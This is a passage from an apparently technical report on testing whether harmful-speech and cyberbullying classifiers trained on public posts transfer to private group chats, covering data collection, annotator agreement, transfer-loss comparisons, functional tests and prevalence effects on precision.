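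Researchers can collect messages from public-link groups without any donors. Liu and colleagues describe a common method in which a script searches Google for invitation links, and researchers join the groups it finds and save the messages that arrive. Studies of WhatsApp have obtained most of their data this way, but *Synopsis* notes that private groups carry the overwhelming majority of the app's messages.

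Collecting messages from groups with public invite links misses every group whose members do not want strangers to join, and searching for those links with political terms favours political groups. Members of public-link groups often do not know each other, so their messages contain fewer private jokes and less shared history. A classifier trained on public posts will probably have better recall and fewer false alarms there than in a private group, although long forwarded texts can make it perform worse if it truncates them. A poor result in public-link groups therefore strongly suggests that the classifier will do poorly in private groups, but a good result is only weak evidence that it will work in them.

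### User reports and tiplines

Users can also send in individual messages. On most platforms they can report a message to the company, and on WhatsApp they can forward a doubtful one to a tipline, a phone number that fact-checkers run. Tiplines reach some material that other methods miss, and according to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025), much content arrives there before it appears in datasets from large public groups. But people use tiplines to ask whether a claim is true, so tiplines are a poor source of threats and personal insults. Forwarded messages also usually arrive without the surrounding conversation.

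Reports cover abuse better, but only the abuse that somebody chose to report. *You Don't Know How I Feel* (Kim, Razi and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that victims of cyberbullying rarely report it. A hateful joke may go unreported in a group where everyone enjoys it. If people mainly report blatant abuse, recall measured on reported messages will overstate recall on abusive messages as a whole. It could also understate it, because victims may report messages that look harmless to anyone else.

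Reported messages cannot provide a useful false positive rate, since few of them are ordinary. A similar problem arises when researchers label only what a classifier has flagged. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for risky chatbot behaviour and ran them on existing conversations. They checked only the flagged responses, so they could estimate precision but not recall or prevalence.

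### Role-play and synthetic chats

In role-play, researchers give volunteers a situation and parts to play, then save the chat. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the four situations the Italian pupils acted out on WhatsApp. In one, a shy boy invites classmates to his ballet performance. In another, a pupil has reported classmates for bringing cigarettes to school.

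Every situation the pupils act out leads to a quarrel, so harm is far more common than in real chats and measured precision will be too high. Recall is probably too high as well, because pupils who have to act out bullying in a short session will tend to use open insults rather than private jokes that take weeks to develop.

Language models can write cyberbullying chats in any quantity, without exposing a real child to abuse. Kazemi and colleagues studied chats written by GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. The prompt named eleven fictional teenagers: a victim, two bullies, four supporters of the victim and four supporters of the bullies. The researchers also explained in the prompt that the chats were for cyberbullying research. When a model refused, they sent the prompt again until they had enough conversations.

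The synthetic chats had roughly the right structure, in that each role took part about as expected and the bullies held the power. But the models got the amount, type and progression of abuse wrong. GPT-4o toned down the harmful content, while Grok-2 exaggerated the aggression. Llama 3.3 came closest overall but made the roles too similar. The bias in a test therefore depends on which model wrote the chats. Recall will probably be too high on Grok-2's chats because open aggression is easier to detect, and it could be too low on GPT-4o's milder ones.

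The comparison data that Kazemi and colleagues call "authentic" were an English version of the role-played chats. A synthetic chat that passed all their checks would resemble pupils acting out bullying, which may differ from real bullying. The three models are also old, and newer ones may make different mistakes. GPT-4o labelled all the synthetic messages, so a classifier that made the same mistakes as GPT-4o would be marked correct on them.

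Synthetic chats can't show how common harm is, either. Akpinar and colleagues say this about their own synthetic data, which they generated with prompts meant to draw out the behaviours they were studying. Synthetic chats are more useful for finding a classifier's specific weaknesses. For example, a tester could generate the same threat in ten spellings and count how many the classifier catches.

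### One definition and enough of the conversation

Annotators should use the same written definition for private messages and public posts. Otherwise a difference in definition can look like an effect of the platform, as in several of the tests on public data. The labels that come with a public dataset usually follow its creators' rules, so the tester will need to relabel a sample of those posts. Ideally the same people label both sets during the same period, in case their standards change.

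The definition should tell annotators how to label cases that are common in chats, such as an insult about someone who is absent or a hateful text that a member forwards to criticise it. Annotators also need a rule for doubtful cases. Lu and colleagues told theirs not to read too much into ambiguous language, emoji or slang unless the context supported it. This probably prevented some arbitrary labels, but may also have excluded harm that only the teenagers would have recognised.

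Annotators should see at least as much of the conversation as the classifier does. In Lu and colleagues' study, annotators saw ten earlier messages, while the language model received 50. If the model correctly recognised harassment because of something 30 messages back, the test could have counted this as a false alarm. Annotators can see more than the classifier, including the replies, because the label should record whether the message was harmful, and mistakes the classifier makes for lack of context are real errors.

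Annotators may skip long message histories because they take time to read. The tester can show about the last 20 messages and let annotators scroll back further. The tester can also record how far they scroll and ask them to mark messages they could not judge without knowing the people involved.

### Outsiders and the people in the chat

Park and colleagues had donors and six outside research assistants judge the same private messages. The assistants were all students, aged from about 18 to their early twenties. Donors marked messages that had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe, and the assistants applied the same definition. The study covers 674 pictures, videos and other media items that at least one group had flagged. Donors flagged 41 and assistants flagged 645, but both groups flagged only 12 of the same items.

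| Share of flagged items | Donors | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as harassment | 38% | 13% |
| Labelled as sexual messages | 16% | 47% |
| Aimed personally at the donor | 88% | 13% |
| Humorous | 10% | 57% |
| Sent by a friend, where the relationship was known | 3% | 90% |

The assistants flagged many sexual jokes between friends that the donors had not marked. They also missed harassment that looked innocent. One donor had received 13 selfies from someone who kept demanding ratings, and another felt targeted by an ordinary meme about being lost in class. Measured against the donors' flags, the assistants had a recall of 0.29 (12/41) and a precision of 0.02 (12/645).

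The donors' flags are an incomplete record of harm. Donors did not mark screenshots in which they had harassed someone, and some may have missed items because they had thousands of messages to review. The definition also covered drugs, nudity and self-injury, so the figures for harmful speech alone could be quite different.

Kim and colleagues found a similar gap in posts from TalkLife, a peer-support app on which writers choose a category for each post. Of 2,000 posts, the writers had placed 1,200 under "Bullying", but five students labelled only 535 as bullying. A simple classifier trained on the writers' choices had recall of 0.72 and precision of 0.61, compared with 0.29 and 0.80 for one trained on the students' labels.

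The test used the writers' choices as the correct answers, which favoured the first classifier. That classifier was also trained on more examples of bullying, which alone makes a classifier flag more. Overall accuracy was almost the same (0.61 and 0.60), so the students' labels mainly made the classifier flag less. The posts also describe bullying that happened elsewhere, whereas a harmful-speech classifier has to find the abusive messages themselves.

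Most public training data are labelled by people outside the conversation, so a classifier trained on them learns to match outsiders' judgments of harm. If outsiders also label the test messages, the classifier will probably score better than it would against labels from the chat's members. Members' labels are harder to get and may conflict, since a bully and a victim can both be in the chat. A reasonable compromise is for outsiders to label every message and for donors to label a random sample of their own chats. The tester can then report results against each set of labels.

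The choice of outside annotators also affects the labels. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) cites a study in which Black annotators were more likely than white ones to rate anti-Black posts as offensive. The paper recommends annotators with an insider's perspective when the definition leaves room for judgement. Labelling private chats takes a lot of judgement even with a detailed definition.

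### What 97% agreement can hide

Two annotators agreed on 97.2% of the Instagram messages that Lu and colleagues collected, yet Cohen's kappa was only 0.112. Kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Solving for chance agreement gives

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.972 − 0.112) / (1 − 0.112) = 0.968

Two people who applied the harassment label at random, but just as often, would therefore have agreed on about 96.8% of messages. Nearly all the agreement was on harmless messages.

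We can roughly reconstruct the labels by assuming that both annotators used the harassment label equally often. If each gave it to a share q of the messages, then p_e = q² + (1 − q)², so q is about 1.6%. For the 14,604 messages, this gives:

| | Second annotator: harassment | Second annotator: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harassment | 30 | 204 | 234 |
| First annotator: harmless | 204 | 14,166 | 14,370 |
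| Total | 234 | 14,370 | 14,604 |

When one annotator chose "harassment", the other agreed only 13% of the time (30/234). By chance, they would have shared about four harassment labels instead of 30. The annotators therefore recognised some of the same harassment, but a single annotator's harassment label was very unreliable.

They may still have been careful, since kappa tends to be low when harm is rare. Suppose two annotators each recognise 80% of harmful messages and wrongly label 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Their kappa will be 0.70 if 30% of messages are harmful, but 0.23 if only 0.5% are, because most of the messages they label harmful will then be harmless. Kappa on a dataset full of abuse is therefore a poor guide to the kappa the same annotators would get on ordinary chats.

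A third annotator alone decided the disputed labels, although Lu and colleagues describe the final labels as a complete consensus. Nobody tested whether another person would have made the same choices. Errors in the final labels limit the score any classifier can reach. If ten of the 40 harassment labels in the test set were wrong, a perfect classifier would score a recall of only 0.75.

Discussion can also make agreement look higher than it was. Kim and colleagues' students raised their kappa from 0.47 to 0.79 in a two-hour workshop. In a separate task, Lu and colleagues' evaluators compared replies to harassment, and their average kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.98 after four meetings. Such discussions may improve the labels, but the later figures no longer measure independent agreement. A tester should report the kappa from before any discussion, along with the full table of counts.

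Extra labels are most valuable for messages that at least one annotator has called harmful. The reconstruction above has about 440 of these. Five more opinions on each would have added 2,200 labels to the 29,000 that Lu and colleagues already had. A random sample of the remaining messages should get extra labels too, in case both annotators missed a harmful one. The tester can then report recall separately for messages that nearly everyone called harmful and for those that divided the annotators.

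## Comparisons that isolate the loss from transfer

A classifier may score lower on private chats than on public posts because it transfers badly, or because the chats are harder to classify. To separate these causes, a tester has to train a second classifier on chats and compare both on the same chat messages. Mistakes in choosing or splitting those messages can hide the loss or exaggerate it. The tester also has to label chats, because the tester cannot tell from unlabelled messages whether a classifier has transferred well.

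### Four combinations of training and test data

Suppose a tester trains the same model three times: on public posts, on chats, and on both together. In each test, the tester sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of the harmless messages, then measures recall. The results might be:

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Public posts | 70% |
| Public posts | Chats | 35% |
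| Chats | Chats | 55% |
| Both | Chats | 60% |

The classifier trained on public posts catches 70% of harmful public posts but only 35% of harmful chat messages, a raw drop of 35 points. The classifier trained on chats catches 55% of the harmful chat messages, so 15 points of the drop (70 − 55) reflect the greater difficulty of classifying chats, which may contain fewer clues or have less reliable labels. The other 20 points (55 − 35) are the transfer loss.

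Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give the general rule:

raw drop = transfer loss + difference in difficulty

One study measured over 14,000 shifts between domains in seven language tasks, such as sentiment analysis and summarisation. When a model's score dropped sharply in a new domain, that domain was often harder for any model. In every task, a model's score in a new domain was more closely related to the score of a model trained there than to its own score in its home domain. None of the tasks was harm detection, but the results suggest that a good score on public posts is a poor predictor of performance in private group chats.

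The raw score can rise despite a transfer loss if the new test set is easier, as it did when Swamy and colleagues moved from OLID to the Founta test set. A chat test set made up mostly of blatant threats could also raise the score.

*Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012) uses a ratio of error rates alongside the loss. In the example above, the classifier trained on public posts misses 65% of harmful chat messages and the one trained on chats misses 45%, so the ratio is 1.4. The ratio is useful for comparing targets of different difficulty, because the same 20-point loss can give very different ratios. The ratio would be 5 if the share of missed messages rose from 5% to 25%.

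The classifier trained on both sets reaches 60%, so the public posts are still useful to a developer who has labelled chats. A result below 55% would suggest that the two sets of labels contradict each other. Some of the gain may come from having more training data. To check this, the tester can replace half of the training chats with public posts. If recall falls, a public post is less useful than a chat message as training data.

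A language model that follows a written policy may have no training set of this kind, but the tester can compare two versions of its instructions, one with examples and revisions based only on public posts and the other with examples and revisions based only on chats. Calderon and colleagues made a similar comparison using examples from different domains and found smaller losses than with fine-tuning. In sentiment analysis, the average loss was 0.5 points for GPT-4 and 3.8 for the best fine-tuned model.

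A model that loses little in transfer can still score poorly. On a harder task, identifying what reviewers thought of particular product features, GPT-4 fell only from 51.0 to 47.9. The fine-tuned model lost far more, falling from 74.4 to 47.2, but finished with nearly the same score as GPT-4.

### A fair comparison between the classifiers

The estimate of transfer loss depends on how good the classifier trained on chats is. With only 500 chat messages for training, that classifier might have a recall of 42% instead of 55%. The estimated loss would then be 7 points instead of 20, even though the classifier trained on public posts would have the same 35% recall in both cases.

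The tester should therefore train both classifiers on the same number of messages. It is also useful to test a version trained on all the available public posts, since a developer would probably use that one. Equal sizes are not enough if both training sets are very small. The tester can train the chat classifier on a quarter, half and all of its data. If recall still rises between half and all of the data, the true loss is probably larger than the measured one.

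The two training sets should also have the same share of harmful messages. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko changed the share of toxic comments in their training set, their classifier's recall on harmful tweets rose as its accuracy on normal ones fell, or the reverse. This share mattered much more than the size of the training set.

*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a classifier trained on hate speech against one group, such as women, would recognise hate speech against another. F1 often fell from over 0.70 on the same group to under 0.40 on a different one. Class balance and the choice of datasets can't explain the drop, because each training set was 30% hate speech and drew equally on the same four datasets. But the training sets ranged from 1,816 texts for Christians to 27,960 for women, so size could explain some of the differences.

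A shared definition has to cover harmless messages as well as harmful ones. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, combined several datasets of tweets, including two labelled only for misogyny. A racist tweet could count as harmless in those two and hateful in another. They point out that the only solution is to relabel the data.

A classifier trained on target data can do worse than one trained on other data. Bourgeade and colleagues trained the T5 model on the HatEval dataset's tweets about immigrants. It had a macro F1 of 0.39 on test tweets from the same dataset, but 0.65 when they trained it on the Founta dataset instead. Taken literally, this is a transfer loss of −26 points. They suspect that HatEval's training and test tweets differ a great deal. The same could happen with chats if the training messages came from large village groups and the test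 messages from families. A tester who finds a negative transfer loss should check for such a difference before concluding that the classifier transfers well.

### Tests that locate the cause

If there is a transfer loss, the tester can look for its causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Relabel the public posts by the rules used for chats, then retrain | The new classifier catches more harm in chats |
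| Length | Test on public posts of the same lengths as the chat messages | Recall is much lower than on public posts in general |
| Topic | Remove training posts on subjects that do not come up in the chats | Recall on chats rises at the same false positive rate |
| Context | Run both classifiers with and without the earlier messages | The gap between the classifiers changes |
| Threshold | Keep the scores and change only the threshold | Recall recovers without too many false alarms |

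The tester can also run the original classifier on the relabelled public posts. If its recall falls from 70% to 50%, the change of definition caused the 20-point drop, because the posts are the same. For the length test, the tester should pick posts that were already short, because cutting a long post may remove the harmful part.

Removing posts on certain topics also changes the size and class balance of the training set, so the tester should compare the results with those from removing an equal number of harmless posts at random. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko got better results after removing comments about Wikipedia business. Topic probably explains those gains, since changing the class balance alone did not improve results on harmful and normal tweets together.

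The context test has to include both classifiers because earlier messages can make the chats easier for any model to classify. Suppose they raise recall from 35% to 45% for the classifier trained on public posts, and from 55% to 65% for the one trained on chats. Both have improved, but the transfer loss is still 20 points. If recall rose to 50% and 60% instead, the loss would have halved to 10 points.

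Fixing the false positive rate at 1%, as in the example, already removes the effect of a badly placed threshold. A developer who keeps the threshold chosen on public posts may get very different results. Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, trained a classifier on COLD, a dataset of comments from the Chinese sites Zhihu and Weibo. They then used it unchanged on newer or separately collected comments from four sites. Their published figures imply these rates:

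| Test data | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| COLD | 88% | 23% |
| Weibo | 34% | 11% |
| Xiaohongshu | 14% | 9% |
| Tieba | 49% | 31% |
| Zhihu | 53% | 31% |

On Weibo and Xiaohongshu, the classifier flagged fewer offensive comments and fewer harmless ones, so a lower threshold would recover some of the lost recall. On Tieba and Zhihu, recall fell while the false positive rate rose. No threshold could restore both to their old levels, because the classifier's scores separated offensive comments from harmless ones less well than before. The study had no classifier trained only on the new comments for comparison, so these drops may not be due to transfer alone.

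The effects measured in the separate tests will rarely add up to the whole transfer loss. For instance, short messages tend to need more context, so supplying the earlier messages may fix some of the errors the tester had attributed to length.

### Faults that distort the comparison

If the tester splits messages at random, parts of one conversation can end up in both the training and test sets, as almost certainly happened with Corazza and colleagues' role-played chats. The classifier trained on chats can then learn a group's nicknames and running jokes that also appear in the test set. This raises its score and exaggerates the transfer loss, because the classifier trained on public posts has no such advantage. The tester can detect the problem by holding out whole groups and checking whether the score drops.

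Forwarded texts can make the transfer loss look smaller than it is. If a hateful text circulated on Facebook before it reached a private group, the classifier may have been trained on it. Searching the training posts and the group-chat test messages for near-identical texts will find most such cases.

Public datasets can also overlap. T5 had a macro F1 of 0.67 on Evalita, a misogyny dataset, when Bourgeade and colleagues trained it on Evalita alone, and 0.83 when they trained it on a mixture of four datasets. But one of the four, HatEval, took most of its tweets about women from Evalita and another dataset in the mixture. The training data could have included some of the test tweets, which may explain part of the gain.

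Copying can cause the same problem within one dataset. Developers sometimes duplicate the rare harmful posts to balance the classes before splitting the data, so copies of a post can end up in both the training and test sets. Yin and Zubiaga describe a re-examination of two leading hate speech models that found this fault in one and found that the other's developers had extracted features from the training and test data together. Both models lost around 30 points of macro F1 when tested on a different dataset.

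Another fault is using the classifier being tested to choose the test messages, as Wich and colleagues did for part of their Telegram sample. A sign of this is that the classifier flags a much larger share of the test set than of the chats it came from. A test set made up only of a classifier's mistakes would give it a score of zero, however good it was. Ren, Zhao and Wang collected their classifier's mistakes but used them for further training, and tested it on 500 separately sampled comments from each site.

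Tuning on the test set is harder to spot from the results. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts, each with a true recall of 50%, on a test set with 40 harmful messages. If their errors were independent, the best prompt would appear to have a recall of about 62% by luck. Prompts usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the reported score will still tend to fall on new messages. The developer can avoid this by choosing prompts, thresholds and models on a separate tuning set and using the test set once.

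Finally, researchers may treat public-link groups as private. The paper's title may mention only "WhatsApp groups", so a reader has to check how the researchers joined. If they used public links, the result could miss most of the loss that would occur in groups of friends. Testers with messages from both kinds of group should report the results for each separately.

### Splits by group, person and time

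The tester should put all of a group's messages in either the training set or the test set. People carry their spelling and favourite insults from one group to another, so no one's messages should appear in both sets. The tester can ensure this only if the anonymised data give each person the same code in every group. Where groups share many members, the tester may have to delete some people's messages from one set.

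A split by time is also useful, because a deployed classifier will have to handle slang and events newer than its training data. The tester can train on messages sent before a certain date and test on later ones. The strictest version tests only on later messages from new people in new groups, which leaves much less data for testing. If the test groups contain 20% of all messages and half of those were sent after the cut-off date, only 10% of all messages are left for the test.

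The same idea works for whole platforms. A developer with labelled posts from Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and Discord can train on three of them and test on the fourth, repeating this until each platform has been the test once. These tests require no private messages and help the developer choose a design that works on unfamiliar data.

The loss in a single transfer can be much larger than the average. In sentiment analysis, one large model that Calderon and colleagues tested lost 3 points on average but almost 20 in its worst transfer. The loss in private groups could be larger than on any of the public platforms, since none of those tests involves a move to private conversation.

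### HateCheck and tests written for chats

A functional test checks one specific ability with examples written for that purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, a set of 29 such tests for hate speech classifiers, with 3,728 short English texts. They chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" contrasts with "I hate immigrants".

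The contrasts exposed weaknesses that an overall score would not have shown. Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy was lowest, at 3.8%, on negated hate, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die. It also flagged most of the texts that quoted hate to condemn it. These results are from December 2020, and a current model may do much better, but developers can still use the tests to look for weaknesses.

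HateCheck needs changes before it can test a classifier for private chats. Each test case is a single text with no surrounding conversation. HateCheck also defines hate speech as abuse aimed at protected groups, which is narrower than harmful speech. It labels "I will hurt you" as non-hateful, so a classifier that correctly flags it as a threat would be scored as wrong.

Researchers have adapted the tests to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of them have no direct equivalents. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) asked local experts in Southeast Asia which groups and slurs to include. Language models then drafted translations of 655 sentence templates, and native speakers corrected them. Three native speakers checked each of the 16,415 finished cases, and the researchers kept the 83% that had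 unanimous labels and no quality problems.

One of those quality problems was needing context to understand the text. That is a sensible reason to reject a case about single posts, but a chat version should include such cases on purpose. The writer can keep the final message the same and change what came before it:

| Final message | Harmful after | Harmless after |
|---|---|---|
| "Congratulations" | Members spend the day mocking someone for failing an exam | Someone passes an exam |
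| "I'm going to kill you" | The writer threatens the same person all week | A friend gives away the end of a film |
| "What a cow" | A member describes meeting a classmate | A member describes the animal blocking the road |
| "Everyone should read this" | The writer forwards a call to attack migrants | The writer forwards a fact-check of that call |

Some test pairs can put the same message in two conversations, one that makes it harmful and one that makes it harmless. The tester should count a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both versions right. A classifier that ignores the conversation will give the same answer twice, so it will get half the messages right but none of the pairs. Other pairs can test whether the classifier recognizes an insult split across several messages, by comparing "nobody", "likes", "you" with "nobody", "likes", "Mondays".

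People who use similar chats should check that the cases sound natural. A language model can help write them, but it needs a length limit taken from real chats. When Ng and colleagues had a model write extra cases, these averaged 15.6 words, compared with 10.4 for those built from templates.

Passing these tests does not show how well a classifier will work in practice. The test writer chooses how many cases of each kind to include, and the proportions need not match those in any real group. A classifier might pass every test about exams and still miss most of the abuse in a group that never mentions exams. Röttger and colleagues call this negative predictive power, meaning that a failure reveals a weakness but a pass shows only that the classifier lacks that particular weakness. They also left out humour, which is common in private chats, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

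The HateCheck cases are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. A low score is just as hard to convert into an error rate on real messages, because the writer may have chosen unusually difficult cases. The tester still needs a random sample of real messages to estimate that rate.

### Why unlabelled chats cannot certify transfer

Labelling chats is expensive, so a developer might hope to measure how different they are from public posts and work out the loss from that. The best-known result on this question is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved:

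target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Here, error is the share of all messages that a classifier gets wrong. Two classifiers of the type in use may disagree with each other at different rates on source messages and on target messages. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of such classifiers. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier of that type could reach.

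The proof is short. Let h be the classifier under test and h* the one that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a chat message, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on chats.
2. By the definition of divergence, their disagreement rate on chats is at most half the divergence higher than on public posts.
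3. If they disagree about a public post, one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. With a source error of 4%, a divergence of 0.1 and a λ of 3%, the target error can be at most 4 + 5 + 3 = 12%, where the 5 is half the divergence as a percentage.

The developer can calculate the source error from labelled public posts and estimate the divergence from unlabelled messages, but λ depends on how people would label the chats. Suppose the two platforms have exactly the same mix of texts, and 10% of them are "you idiot", which is always abuse on the public platform and always affectionate in the chats. All other texts have the same labels on both platforms. The divergence is zero, yet a classifier that makes no mistakes on public posts will be wrong about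 10% of chat messages. λ is also 10%, because any classifier must be wrong about "you idiot" on one platform or the other. If "you idiot" were abuse in the chats too, λ would be zero, but the unlabelled chats would look the same.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on Amazon reviews, they treated λ as negligible. That was reasonable because "excellent" is praise whether the product is a book or a frying pan. The assumption is much less safe for private group chats, where an insult between friends may not be hostile.

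Making the two sets of messages look more alike does not solve the problem. Some methods train a model to represent source and target texts so similarly that a second model cannot tell them apart. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that this can increase λ. The model may discard the details it needs to label both sets correctly.

Even the divergence is hard to measure. The usual estimate is the proxy A-distance, which comes from training a model to tell source texts from target texts. If that model is wrong about a share e of new texts, half of them from each platform, then

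proxy A-distance = 2 × (1 − 2e)

The distance is 0 if the model is only guessing and 2 if it is always right. Ben-David and colleagues note that such an estimate can be lower than the divergence in their bound, so a bound calculated from it is not guaranteed to hold.

The Chinese study shows that the distance can be a poor guide to errors. Weibo and Xiaohongshu were almost equally far from COLD (1.67 and 1.69), but the classifier caught 34% of the offensive comments on Weibo and only 14% on Xiaohongshu. A likely reason is that 86% of the offensive comments on Xiaohongshu were implicit, using devices such as sarcasm and metaphor, compared with 51% on Weibo. Weibo was also one of the sources of COLD, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean a change of platform. Ren, Zhao and Wang think differences in date, topic and text cleaning contributed.

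Calderon and colleagues compared transfer loss with a simpler measure, the difference in word frequencies between domains. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between the two was 0.73 in sentiment analysis but only 0.02 in question answering. Measures like these can help a developer decide which chats to label first, but the developer still needs the labels.

Other methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source items above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. They then predict target accuracy from the share of unlabelled target items above the same threshold. On a range of image and language datasets, these predictions were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.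 But they prove that no method can work for every kind of shift without further assumptions. In the "you idiot" example, the classifier could be very confident and wrong every time.

The bound is also weak for this task because it combines missed harmful messages and false alarms into one error rate. If one message in 200 is harmful, even a guarantee that the target error is below 1% would allow a classifier to miss every harmful message.

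With labelled chats, the developer can at least put an upper limit on λ by taking the classifier trained on both sets and adding its error on public posts to its error on chats. Sampling error aside, a low sum shows that one classifier can serve both platforms. A high sum is less conclusive, because the developer may have missed a better classifier.

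## Measuring errors when harmful messages are rare

A classifier's F1 can fall from 0.48 on a research dataset to 0.14 on private messages just because harm is rarer there, even if the classifier is no worse at recognising it. To measure transfer loss, a tester needs measures that don't change with prevalence. The tester also needs enough harmful messages, and finding them can mean reading thousands of harmless ones.

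### Precision, F1 and prevalence

Suppose a classifier with recall r and false positive rate f runs on N messages, and a share p of them are harmful. It correctly flags rpN messages and wrongly flags f(1 − p)N. Precision is the correct share of these flags, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Toxic-bert's results on the Instagram messages that Lu and colleagues studied give r = 32.5% and f = 1.8%. In the table, these two rates stay fixed and only the prevalence changes.

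| Prevalence | Precision | F1 for the harmful class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.53% (the Instagram messages) | 8.8% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 48.7% | 0.39 |
| 30% | 88.5% | 0.48 |

A prevalence of 30% is common in research datasets. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) puts the hateful share of English hate speech datasets at 31%. Someone who compared an F1 of 0.48 on such a dataset with 0.14 on the Instagram messages might report a drop of 34 points, although the classifier's recall and false positive rate were identical on both. Comparing F1 scores across datasets with different shares of harm therefore cannot measure transfer loss. F1 is still a common headline figure. For example, *PersonaHate* (2026) averages it over four hate speech detection benchmarks.

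By the same formula, toxic-bert would need a false positive rate of 0.17%, about a tenth of its actual rate, for half of its flags to be right on chats at a prevalence of 0.53%.

### Measures that can show transfer loss

The safest measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate that would be acceptable in a real system. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% gives about two false alarms for every harmful message in the chats, so 0.1% may be a better choice. Even a low rate is fairly easy to measure because harmless messages are plentiful.

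Another option is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful message above a random harmless one. It does not depend on prevalence either, but it can be high even when precision is low. If every harmful message scores above 97% of the harmless ones and below the other 3%, the area is 0.97, but at a prevalence of 0.5% the highest precision any threshold gives is about 14%.

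A tester who has only published results can put each study's recall and false positive rate into the formula to calculate precision at the same prevalence for every study. Precision and F1 are also fair for comparing two classifiers on the same chats, though the size of the gap between their scores will still depend on how common harmful messages are in those chats.

Even recall and the false positive rate depend on which messages are in the test. Harmless posts found by keyword search often contain slurs or swearing, so a classifier may wrongly flag a larger share of them than of the small talk in a family chat.

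### Tests on random tweets

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, tested classifiers on a representative day of Twitter. They drew 240,000 original tweets at random, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries, from about 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

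The classifiers were scored by average precision. This is calculated by gradually lowering the threshold for flagging a tweet, recording the precision each time the classifier catches another hateful tweet, and averaging those values. Ranking the tweets at random would give an average precision about equal to the share of tweets that are hateful.

Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's functional tests, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The HateCheck figure is the least informative because most of its texts are hateful, so even ranking them at random would score over 50%.

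Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate real-world performance. This is true of precision, but the fall in precision does not show that the classifiers recognise hate less well in ordinary tweets. For English, Perspective API's average precision was 53% or 59% on the academic datasets, depending on which of the paper's tables is correct, and 10% on the random tweets, of which 0.4% were hateful. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, a classifier with 59% precision when 31% of posts are hateful would have about 1% precision when 0.4% are. This comparison is rough because average precision combines many thresholds, but the change in prevalence could account for the whole fall.

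The study's false alarms included offensive tweets that attacked no identity group. These made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. They were at least 2.5 times as common as hateful tweets in every language and country.

*NaijaHate* comes closer to measuring transfer loss, because it trains one model, XLM-T, on several datasets and tests it on the same tweets each time. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 30,000 random Nigerian tweets, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful. They also built an enriched test set, half of it hateful, from tweets that their classifiers had scored highly. The table gives XLM-T's average precision.

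| Training data | Enriched tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain: US posts | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| HSCodeMix: Nigerian tweets about protests and an election | 63.7% | 1.9% |
| HERDPhobia: Nigerian tweets about Fulani herders | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| NaijaHate: Nigerian tweets about many groups | 84.5% | 22.5% |

The classifier trained on US posts looks mediocre but usable on the enriched tweets. It is barely better than chance on the random tweets, where its transfer loss is about 22 points. One reason is that it scored a Hausa greeting as very hateful because the greeting contains a word spelled like an American antisemitic slur. Some of the loss may come from differences in definition, and 49 hateful tweets is a small sample. The enriched set also favours the last row, since classifiers trained on the NaijaHate data selected the tweets in that set.

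The best model overall reached average precision of 34% on the random tweets, compared with 83% to 90% for the leading models on enriched data. No threshold gave it both precision and recall above 50%.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) later expanded the HateDay collection to 540,000 tweets. Tweets labelled as hate under Twitter's policy at the time made up 0.29% of the total on average across the eight languages. The earlier figure of 0.7% came from the same day but included attacks on political groups, so the difference in definition probably explains much of the gap.

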